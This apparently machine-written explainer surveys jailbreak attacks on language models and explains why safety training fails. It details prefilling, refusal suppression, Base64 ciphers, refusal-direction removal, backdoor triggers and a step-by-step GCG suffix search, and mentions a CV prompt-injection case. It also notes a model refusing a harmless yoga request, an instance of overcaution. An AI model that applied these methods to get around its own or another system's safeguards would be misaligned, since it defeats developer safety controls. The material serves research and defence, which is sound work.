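# Jailbreak attacks on language models: how each family works and which defences stop it

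## What is a jailbreak, and what access can an attacker have?

A jailbreak is an input, or a change made in training, that gets a language model to fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. The targets are safety-trained models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers have trained to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. The survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), covers 272 papers on attacks, defences and ways of testing them.

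Five families of attack are common. In suffix optimisation, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model start answering a request when appended to it. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Cipher attacks put the request into code or a rare language, while role-play and persuasion attacks present it as a story or an argument. Evolutionary search mutates a pool of prompts and keeps the ones that come closest to working. The access these attacks require ranges from a chat window to influence over the training data, so the threat from each family depends heavily on who can get the access it needs.

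### From next-token prediction to refusal

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The pick is usually partly random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so the same prompt can get different replies. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. David C stresses in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only ever predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any pasted document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

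In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but doesn't consistently follow or decline requests. Post-training teaches it these behaviours. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. People wrote ideal answers for the base model to imitate. People also compared answers, and OpenAI trained a second model on these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its predictions then served as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this reinforcement learning from human feedback as the principal approach to fine-tuning. Safety training is the part of post-training in which the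 developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests.

Training makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this without using any attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, a hundred times each, in the original wording and at an ordinary temperature. For half of the requests, a grading model classified at least one reply as a harmful answer. Some of those replies were incoherent or off topic, so the true share may be lower, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

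Commercial products add other components around the model, often including guard classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts or replies for harmful content. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail against the product.

### The formal definition

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another survey of the same type, gives a four-line definition. Here, M is the safety-trained model and J is the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model.

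1. P is a harmful request that M would normally refuse.
2. The attacker applies a transformation T and sends T(P) in place of P.
3. The model returns a reply, R = M(T(P)).
4. The jailbreak succeeds if J(R, P) = true, that is, if R fulfils the intent of P.

The judge in the last line compares the reply with the original request, P, and never sees the transformed request, T(P). This matters because a reply can do everything T(P) asks without providing what P asked for. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel, and P is "Who did it?" The attacker sends a T(P) that asks for a scene in which two librarians discuss the last chapter, and the model writes a page about two librarians and a coffee stain on the last chapter. The reply satisfies T(P) but doesn't name the murderer, so a judge that compared it with T(P) would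 wrongly count it as a success.

Hong and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They took saved replies to one attack, which hides requests inside role descriptions, and ran the same grading model over them twice. When the grader saw the attack prompt, it marked 83–94% of the replies as harmful, depending on which helper model had written the prompts. When it saw the original request, the figure fell to 3–18%. Not a word of the replies had changed. (Graders make errors of their own in both directions, so the lower range isn't automatically the true one.)

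T can be almost anything, and it can also leave the prompt unchanged. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) allows for attacks that keep the wording and change the system's settings, such as how it picks tokens. Covering backdoors takes one more extension, because the attacker has tampered with M beforehand and T only adds the trigger. Xu and colleagues exclude such attacks because they assume that the attacker cannot access the training data or fine-tune the model.

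### Two things that are easily mistaken for jailbreaks

The definition covers only requests that a model "would normally refuse", and many test requests don't meet that condition. Hong and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to 11 models without using any attack. The six models they reached through an API (a programming interface to a model on the developer's servers) gave harmful answers to 10.3% of the requests on average, and the five smaller open models to 36.0%. Those rates overstate everyday compliance, because the researchers deliberately filled half the set with requests that models tend to answer, but they provide a baseline for measuring attacks. One of the open models, Ministral-8B, answered 55.2% of the plain requests. Under 16 different attacks its average fell to 24.8%, apparently because the disguises often confused it. On average, an attack changed the reply from harmless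 to harmful for only 8.7% of the requests. Reporting the 24.8% alone would therefore credit the attacks with harmful answers that the model also gave without them.

Prompt injection is the other closely related attack. A third party writes text that hijacks a model when the model reads it while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter is both the user and the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's restrictions.

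People don't always use the terms this way. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people now use it to mean tricking a model directly, which he calls jailbreaking and considers a different issue. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy was wrong to classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output, and it covers indirect prompt injection, as in the CV example, in a separate section. But NIST still writes of an attacker "injecting" a jailbreak, and an attack can combine jailbreaking with indirect prompt injection.

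### Who can see the model, and when do they act?

Two questions sort the five families fairly well. One is how much of the model the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the probability of a given output. An attacker with grey-box access can see some internal signal, typically token probabilities, but not the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies.

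Attacks also differ in when they happen, either during training or at inference, when people are using the finished model. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two distinctions, access and timing, but has no grey-box category between white-box and black-box.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Optimised suffixes; some evolutionary search | Suffix search guided by token probabilities | Ciphers; role-play and persuasion; evolutionary search that scores replies; suffixes built on another model |
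| Training | Backdoors in a model that the attacker trains and uploads | Backdoors through a fine-tuning service | Backdoors through poisoned data or labels |

The bottom row fits less well than the top one because, in training, what an attacker can alter matters more than what the attacker can see. NIST therefore lists control of the training data and control of the model as capabilities separate from knowledge of the model. The fine-tuning cell fits worst. Neither "grey-box" nor "black-box" quite describes a customer who uploads examples to a fine-tuning service and gets back an adjusted model, because the customer changes the weights without seeing them.

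In practice, the most common attacker is an ordinary user with a chat window or an API key, who has black-box access. Some services come close to grey-box access by returning token probabilities or letting users adjust how the model picks tokens. NIST lists withholding these features as one defence, though legitimate users then lose them too.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has full white-box access to it. They may not need a jailbreak prompt, because a little further training on harmful examples can remove the model's refusals altogether. Much of the danger in white-box methods therefore comes from their use against closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones, which are harder to search directly because the provider monitors their use.

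A data annotator is in the bottom right of the table. Developers collect example answers and preference judgements from large numbers of people, and a dishonest contributor can slip in bad examples or false labels without access to the model's weights. Someone who publishes text on web pages that developers later scrape can do the same. The person who uploads a model to a public hub has the most control, over data, weights and training, and the people at risk are those who download the model and build on it. In all of these training cases, anyone who knows the trigger can later use the backdoor with only black-box access, even if someone else planted it.

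### Attack success rate, universality and transfer

The standard measure of a jailbreak attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks. Researchers differ on what counts as an attempt. Some count each reply separately. Another common definition, which Nguyen and colleagues state formally, treats each request as one attempt, which succeeds if the judge finds a jailbreak in any of up to K replies.

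In an invented example, model A refuses ten requests. An attacker with A's weights builds one suffix, appends it to all ten requests and collects five replies to each. The attack succeeds in twelve of the fifty replies, and eight of the ten requests get at least one successful reply. The attack success rate (ASR) is 24% if counted by reply and 80% if counted by request.

The same string worked on most of the requests, so it is a universal jailbreak, at least for the domain those ten requests came from. If the attacker had built ten separate suffixes that each worked on only one request, the ASR could have reached 100% without any of the suffixes being universal. A backdoor trigger is a universal jailbreak by design if the attacker has trained the model to stop refusing whenever the trigger appears.

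The attacker then tries the same suffix on model B, whose weights are private, and again collects five replies per request. The attack succeeds on three of the ten requests. Transfer means that an attack built on one model succeeds on another, so the transfer ASR here is 30% by request. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish in their notation between direct attacks, where the system used to construct the attack is also the target, and transfer attacks, where the two differ. Transfer is also why a white-box method can appear in the black-box column of the table.

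Extra tries raise the per-request figure even when the attack gets no better. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, ninety independent tries have about a 60% chance of at least one success. This calculation is only a guide because real tries are rarely independent and requests differ in difficulty, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Still, an attack success rate is nearly meaningless without the number of attempts.

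### How published taxonomies divide the field

Surveys classify attacks differently, which makes them harder to compare than their vocabulary suggests. Xu and colleagues sort prompt-based attacks into seven types by main mechanism, with no category for backdoors. They put ciphers among attacks on a specific flaw of the model, and persuasion among human-designed strategies. The scheme splits evolutionary search between two groups. AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that uses the model's internal signals, is grouped with the suffix attacks, while GPTFuzzer, which mutates ready-made prompts, is the only attack in a group called "template".

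Zhou, Sun and Meng's *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* classifies 43 methods by the weakness each exploits. Its top-level split, between "training-derived" and "inference-derived" attacks, is based on where the weakness arose, so it differs from the time axis above despite looking similar. A cipher counts as training-derived because it exploits a gap in what the training data covered, even though the attacker does nothing until the model is in use. GCG, the best-known suffix attack, has one label of each kind.

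Even "white-box" has no fixed meaning. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attacks that use only output probabilities, which Hong and colleagues would call grey-box. Hong and colleagues classify backdoors as white-box attacks, but their example is poisoned human feedback, which an annotator can supply without access to the model's internals.

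## Why does safety training leave openings?

Zhou and colleagues sort attacks by the weakness they exploit, which requires knowing what the weaknesses are. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The first two, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, concern how developers train models. The other two, shallow alignment and the refusal direction, concern what this training leaves in the finished model, where researchers with white-box access can measure it. The explanations overlap, so one jailbreak can fit several of them.

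### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that some jailbreaks work by creating a conflict between a model's training to refuse and its tendencies to continue text plausibly and follow instructions. The attacker writes a prompt so that a refusal would either disobey an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

One simple attack tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so a model trained to be helpful tends to follow it. A refusal would then read oddly, because people rarely agree enthusiastically and then immediately decline. Another attack, refusal suppression, forbids the words and habits typical of refusals.

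If the hypothesis is right, an attack's success should depend on what the extra instruction says, not just on its presence. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 in 2023, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and grading the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered one of the requests with no attack at all. Asking for the cheerful opening worked on 7 requests, while asking for "Hello!" instead worked on 2. Refusal suppression worked on 8, but on none when they reversed its rules to invite apologies. These numbers are small, and the cheerful opening failed on all 32 requests against Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

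*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar results. It tested 100 attack templates, each combined with 50 harmful requests, on seven models from 2023 and 2024, for 35,000 attempts in total. It labelled each prompt for 37 human-readable features and estimated which ones directly caused harmful answers. The two that stood out were giving the model an idealised, positive character and the number of steps in the task. Adding such features to prompts raised the success rate. A role and a list of steps give a model more instructions to follow, but they also make a prompt look less like a typical harmful request, so the result doesn't isolate competing objectives as the cause.

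The competing-objectives hypothesis is easy to fit to a jailbreak after the fact, because nearly every successful one contains some instruction that the model followed. The comparisons with "Hello!" and the reversed rules are stronger evidence than a long list of successful attacks because their results could have contradicted the hypothesis.

### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues suggested that a model can therefore understand harmful requests in forms it never learned to refuse. They used Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which GPT-4 had apparently learned in pretraining. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, the attack worked on 11 of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and 12 for Claude v1.3. When only the request was encoded, it worked on 3 for GPT-4 and none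 for Claude v1.3.

Under the hypothesis, a disguise should work only on a model that can read it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker OpenAI model of the time, mostly couldn't read Base64, and 29 of its 32 replies were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. So a more capable model had an opening that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling up models wouldn't fix the problem and might make it worse, since safety training has to cover every new capability.

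Safety training can cover one kind of attack and miss others, as it did with Claude v1.3. The model resisted every role-play attack in the study, and some evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the format more than the harm. But an attack that combined several techniques worked on 27 of the 32 requests. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

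*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by combining techniques that a model blocks individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination. But combined attacks are poor evidence for mismatched generalisation in particular. Those in *Jailbroken* also exploited competing objectives by telling the model how to begin its response and which words to avoid.

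Outsiders can't see what OpenAI or Anthropic put in their safety training, so they can't check directly whether an attack works because training didn't cover that kind of input. They infer the gap in training from the model's failure to refuse, which is close to circular. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. A better test would be to add the missing kind of input to safety training and see whether the attack stops. If the attack still worked after thorough training on such inputs, that would count against that explanation.

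Success rates for attacks in rarely used languages can depend heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 96.0% when checking only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when using a grading model to check for harmful content. A check for refusals can count a reply as a success even when the model misunderstood the request. An attack shows mismatched generalisation only if the model gives a relevant harmful answer, and many apparent successes don't contain one.

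More recent figures suggest that disguising a request now matters less than how it is framed. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that asked for output in a set structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks and small changes to the wording worked 12–15% of the time. These results don't clearly show that competing objectives are the bigger weakness, because bluntly telling the model to ignore its rules also scored in the lower range, and Wei and colleagues classed unusual output formats under mismatched generalisation.

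### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines where in a reply safety training has its effect. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, to a safety-trained model and its base model. At every position in the answer, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the same preceding text. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them, which means safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

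The danger is easiest to see if one splits a reply into its opening and the rest:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening).

Suppose a model must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel. Training has cut the probability that it begins a reply with "The murderer is" to 0.001, but if it does begin that way, it still gives the right name with probability 0.9. The model then reveals the name this way less than once in a thousand replies. But if an attacker can force the opening, the probability rises to 0.9.

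In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and in 2024 Anthropic offered prefilling as a feature for Claude. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens.

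A forced opening can also make a model safer. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2–16% when forced to start with a stock refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. A developer can therefore get most of the appearance of safety by teaching a model a few opening words. Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods encourage this. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom produces harmful openings and so has little chance to learn to recover from them.

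If this hypothesis is right, deeper training should weaken the attacks. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on replies that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. The success rate of five-token prefilling fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and forty-token prefilling fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG, the suffix attack, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Shallow training therefore explains a good part of why suffixes work, but they still succeeded against the retrained model in nearly a fifth of cases.

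Shallowness also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that introduces training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one at tokens 20–100, and the models trained with it resisted prefilling better.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a short affirmative opening after the request cut refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%, yet the probe rated the requests it now answered as just as harmful as those it had refused. The opening couldn't change how the model had already processed the request, but the ratings show that the model had registered the harm strongly and complied anyway.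 When Kwon boosted the harm signal over the first half of a short reply, refusals rose to 42%, compared with 6% when the boost was applied to the second half at double strength and 9% when it was applied only to the first token. The vulnerable stretch is therefore early, but longer than a single token.

Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the forced opening. In a base model with no safety training, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while an equally large block elsewhere made no difference. The opening seems to work mainly because language models continue what they have started, the same tendency towards fluent text that Wei and colleagues described. Most of these experiments used models with under 4 billion parameters, but the basic attack also cut a 14-billion-parameter model's refusals from 100% to 15%.

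### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusing. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

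r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They did this at many layers and positions and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that points along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In an invented space with two dimensions, if r̂ is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then x′ is (0, 4). Everything except the refusal component survives.

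Across 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The effect of removal wasn't always complete. After it, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of test requests when it had its standard system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), compared with 79.9% without the prompt.

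Arditi and colleagues found a suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B and measured its effect on activity along the refusal direction. Harmful requests normally produced strong activity, and adding a random suffix of the same length left it high. The working suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The researchers note that they studied only one suffix on one small model, and that they named the "refusal direction" for what it does, though it might represent something like danger.

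Later work has challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently of one another, and whole cones of directions that all control it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and many of these differed considerably. In Gemma 2, removing any one of them overturned at most 14.1% of refusals across a mixed set of requests, while removing a direction built from all 11 kinds overturned 81.1%. But adding any of the 11 made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Joad and colleagues explain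 that all kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and each kind also has its own, which would account for why a single direction looked sufficient. Their evidence comes from three models of 7–9 billion parameters.

Refusal doesn't seem to be confined to one point in the model. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found that suffixes built to suppress the refusal direction throughout Llama-2-7B-Chat worked better than suffixes aimed only at the layer and position where that direction seemed to matter most.

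A more serious complication is that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. As *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models encode the two along different directions, and that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals under three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B:

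- DAN, which assigns the model a persona, left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal.
- PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

Under PAIR, the refusal direction was active and the model complied anyway, which is a problem for the idea that this one direction determines whether a model refuses. Chua and colleagues also found that harm recognition returned after the model had started writing its answer, strongly under DAN and PAIR and more weakly under CodeAttack.

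They then trained models so that the two signals rise together, which cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7. We would expect this drop if the gap between the signals causes jailbreaks, but the training also taught the models explicit refusals, which may explain some of the improvement.

If jailbreaks work by suppressing these signals, attacks that suppress them more should succeed more often. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models it covered, but the attacks that lowered it most weren't the most successful. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) found no link between success and the suppression of internal features in Llama 2, although only 4 of its 30 attacks succeeded, which is too few to settle much.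 The refusal direction seems useful for switching refusal on and off, but less complete as an explanation of how ordinary jailbreak prompts do so.

### Does reasoning before answering close any of these openings?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to refer to their safety rules in that reasoning. In principle, this should help most with shallow alignment, because the model no longer has to start either refusing or complying in the first few tokens.

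*ShallowDefend* (2026) offers some evidence. Its method has a model assess the conversation first and then produce a token that marks its decision. In a comparison like the one Qi and colleagues made, the effect of safety training spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded, rather than being concentrated at the start. This suggests that forcing the first words of the final answer would come too late to matter. It doesn't show that the assessment itself is hard to manipulate, and the same kind of attack might work again if an attacker could write the opening of the assessment.

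Reasoning might also help with disguised requests. Chua and colleagues found that models recognise harm while writing about it, which suggests that a model could notice the problem with a coded request if it restated the request in plain words before answering. This is an inference, since their experiments didn't test reasoning models. Reasoning seems less likely to help with competing objectives, because the model could reason its way from a persuasive story to the attacker's conclusion.

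### Which attack family exploits which weakness?

The original two hypotheses don't explain suffix attacks well. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both and adds a third, "lack of robustness", in which safety training covered a kind of harmful request but with too few examples for the model to keep refusing when the input changes slightly. This describes suffix attacks reasonably well, but the measurements of reply openings and refusal directions explain more about how they work.

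Backdoors differ from other attacks because the attacker creates the weakness, but shallow alignment still seems to make it easier to create. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data containing a backdoor, the trigger produced harmful answers 90.9% of the time. When they limited how far training could change the first five tokens of a reply, the figure dropped to 10.9%.

| Attack family | Weakness it mainly exploits | How firm is the pairing? |
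|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimisation | Shallow alignment; suppression of the refusal direction | Supported in small open models. Deeper training removed only part of the effect |
| Backdoors | The attacker's influence over training, helped by shallow alignment | Supported for backdoors added by fine-tuning. Conjecture for data poisoned before or during safety training |
| Ciphers and rare languages | Mismatched generalisation | Partly supported by the Base64 results and CodeAttack. Conjecture for closed models, whose training data is secret |
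| Role-play | Competing objectives | Partly supported by DAN, which suppressed refusal but not harm recognition |
| Persuasion | Competing objectives | Conjecture. Rewording can also hide the harm, as PAIR did |
| Evolutionary search | No fixed weakness; it keeps whatever scores well | Conjecture. The weakness probably depends on the prompts that the search starts from |

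## How does suffix optimisation find text that switches off a refusal?

Forcing the first few words of a reply can be enough to get a harmful answer, but most chat products don't let users write any part of the reply. Suffix optimisation gets around this restriction by finding a suffix that makes the model likely to produce an agreeable opening itself.

The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The search needs white-box access to some model, but anyone can paste the finished suffix into a chat window. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a perplexity filter can often catch it.

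### The target opening and the loss

The attacker first chooses a target, the words the reply should begin with. Zou and colleagues used "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. For the model that must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel, the request might be "Tell me who did it" and the target "Sure, here is who did it".

A longer or shorter target would cause problems. If the target were a complete answer, the attacker would have to write one in advance, and the suffix would fit only that request. If it were just "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, such as one amounting to "never mind, tell me a joke", because that also makes "Sure" a likely first word. Restating the request in the target helps keep the reply on topic.

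The program then needs a number that falls as the target becomes more likely. GCG uses the loss

L = −log p(target | prompt),

where the prompt includes the suffix and the logarithm is natural. If the model were certain to begin with the target, the loss would be 0. The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token.

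Some of these terms are harder to reduce than others. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked them separately during GCG runs and found that the first token was the main obstacle. This is what we would expect if safety training mostly changes how replies begin.

The loss covers only the opening of the response. GCG relies on the model to continue with a real answer, but the model can write "Sure, here is who did it" and then refuse. A low loss therefore suggests that the attack will work but doesn't guarantee it.

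### Why is text harder to optimise than an image?

Researchers were using gradients to fool image classifiers about a decade before GCG. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether lightening or darkening it slightly would raise the probability of a wrong label. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises this probability, then repeats the process. This works well because gradients are accurate for small changes.

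The program can only change a token by replacing it with a different one, and a gradient is much less reliable for predicting the effect of such a large change than that of a small one. The program also can't try every suffix, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

The model's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. An attacker with the weights can adjust these numbers slightly, as with the pixels of an image, and Zou and colleagues found this fairly easy. But the resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to real tokens, so the attacker can't type them into a chat window.

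*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much the restriction to real tokens weakens an attack. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ten small steps in embedding space jailbroke Qwen2.5-3B on 72.1% of requests and Llama-2-7B on 49.3%. GCG, using real tokens, succeeded on 49.4% and 17.2%. The true gap is probably larger, because the embedding tests left out requests that the models would have answered without an attack.

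Jailbreaks are in one respect easier than earlier attacks on text, because the attacker can add any text that works, even nonsense. Someone trying to fool a film-review classifier has to preserve the review's meaning, or the "wrong" label might become the right one. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody found such an effective attack sooner partly because earlier researchers focused on classifiers.

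### One step of GCG

GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of token swaps and then checks a sample of them exactly. Each step goes as follows, with Zou and colleagues' settings in brackets:

1. Take the current suffix (20 tokens, initially a meaningless placeholder).
2. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which the current token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, as if they could vary continuously.
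3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient (k = 256).
4. Draw a random batch of B swaps from the shortlists, each of which changes one token (B = 512).
5. Run the model on every candidate in the batch and compute its exact loss.
6. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss and start again (500 steps).

The gradient in the second step gives an estimate for every possible swap at once. If g is the gradient at one position, then replacing the old token with a new one changes the loss by roughly

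ΔL ≈ g[new] − g[old].

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and the program checks a tenth of them. A full run still requires 256,000 exact evaluations.

In "greedy coordinate gradient", "coordinate" means that the method changes one position at a time, and "greedy" means that it takes the best available swap without looking ahead. In the published algorithm, the best candidate in the batch replaces the current suffix even if its loss is slightly higher.

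In a toy version, the request is again "Tell me who did it" and the suffix consists of three invented tokens, "blen dask orv". The target has a probability of 0.10, so the loss is −log 0.10 = 2.30. The batch contains three swaps:

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact p(target) | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dask" → "mip" | 1.50 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| "dask" → "fen" | 1.90 | 0.11 | 2.21 |
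| "orv" → "tull" | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

Judged by the gradient, "mip" is the most promising swap, but it raises the loss. "Tull" ranks last of the three by gradient but performs best when tested, doubling the probability of the target. GCG keeps "tull", so the next step starts from "blen dask tull" with a loss of 1.61.

The same example shows how GCG differs from its precursors. HotFlip (2017) makes the swap with the best gradient, so it would have chosen "mip" and made the suffix worse. AutoPrompt (2020) evaluates several swaps exactly, but only at one position, chosen beforehand. If it had picked the middle position, its best swap would have been "fen".

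Considering every position made GCG much more effective than AutoPrompt. In one test, Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output 100 specific harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded with 88 and AutoPrompt with 25, using the same number of evaluations per step. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous values and convert them into tokens, succeeded with none.

Later experiments suggest that the exact evaluations matter more than the gradient. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection against AI agents. When they replaced the gradient shortlists with random tokens and kept everything else, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Ciosek and colleagues kept the shortlists but replaced the real gradient with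 a prediction that takes less compute. The search ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast, with similar success rates.

Random gibberish is usually not enough. Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes without any search, and these worked on only 5.9% of HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B.

### One suffix for many requests and models

To build a universal jailbreak, the attacker optimises one suffix against many requests by adding up their losses and gradients. Zou and colleagues scaled the gradients before adding them so that no single request would dominate. They also found it better to start with one request and add another only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The attacker can also optimise the suffix against several models by adding their losses together. Combining the models' gradients is simple if they divide text into the same tokens.

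On Vicuna-7B, suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised for individual requests worked on 99 of 100. A single universal suffix, optimised on 25 requests, worked on 98% of 100 new ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to attack. Surprisingly, individually optimised suffixes worked on only 56% of requests, while a universal suffix worked on 84% of new ones. This is a guess, but a suffix that has to work on 25 requests may be less likely to exploit a quirk that makes the model begin with the intended opening and then refuse.

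Zou and colleagues then tested transfer to closed models. They built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and tried them on 388 new requests:

| Target (2023) | No attack | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
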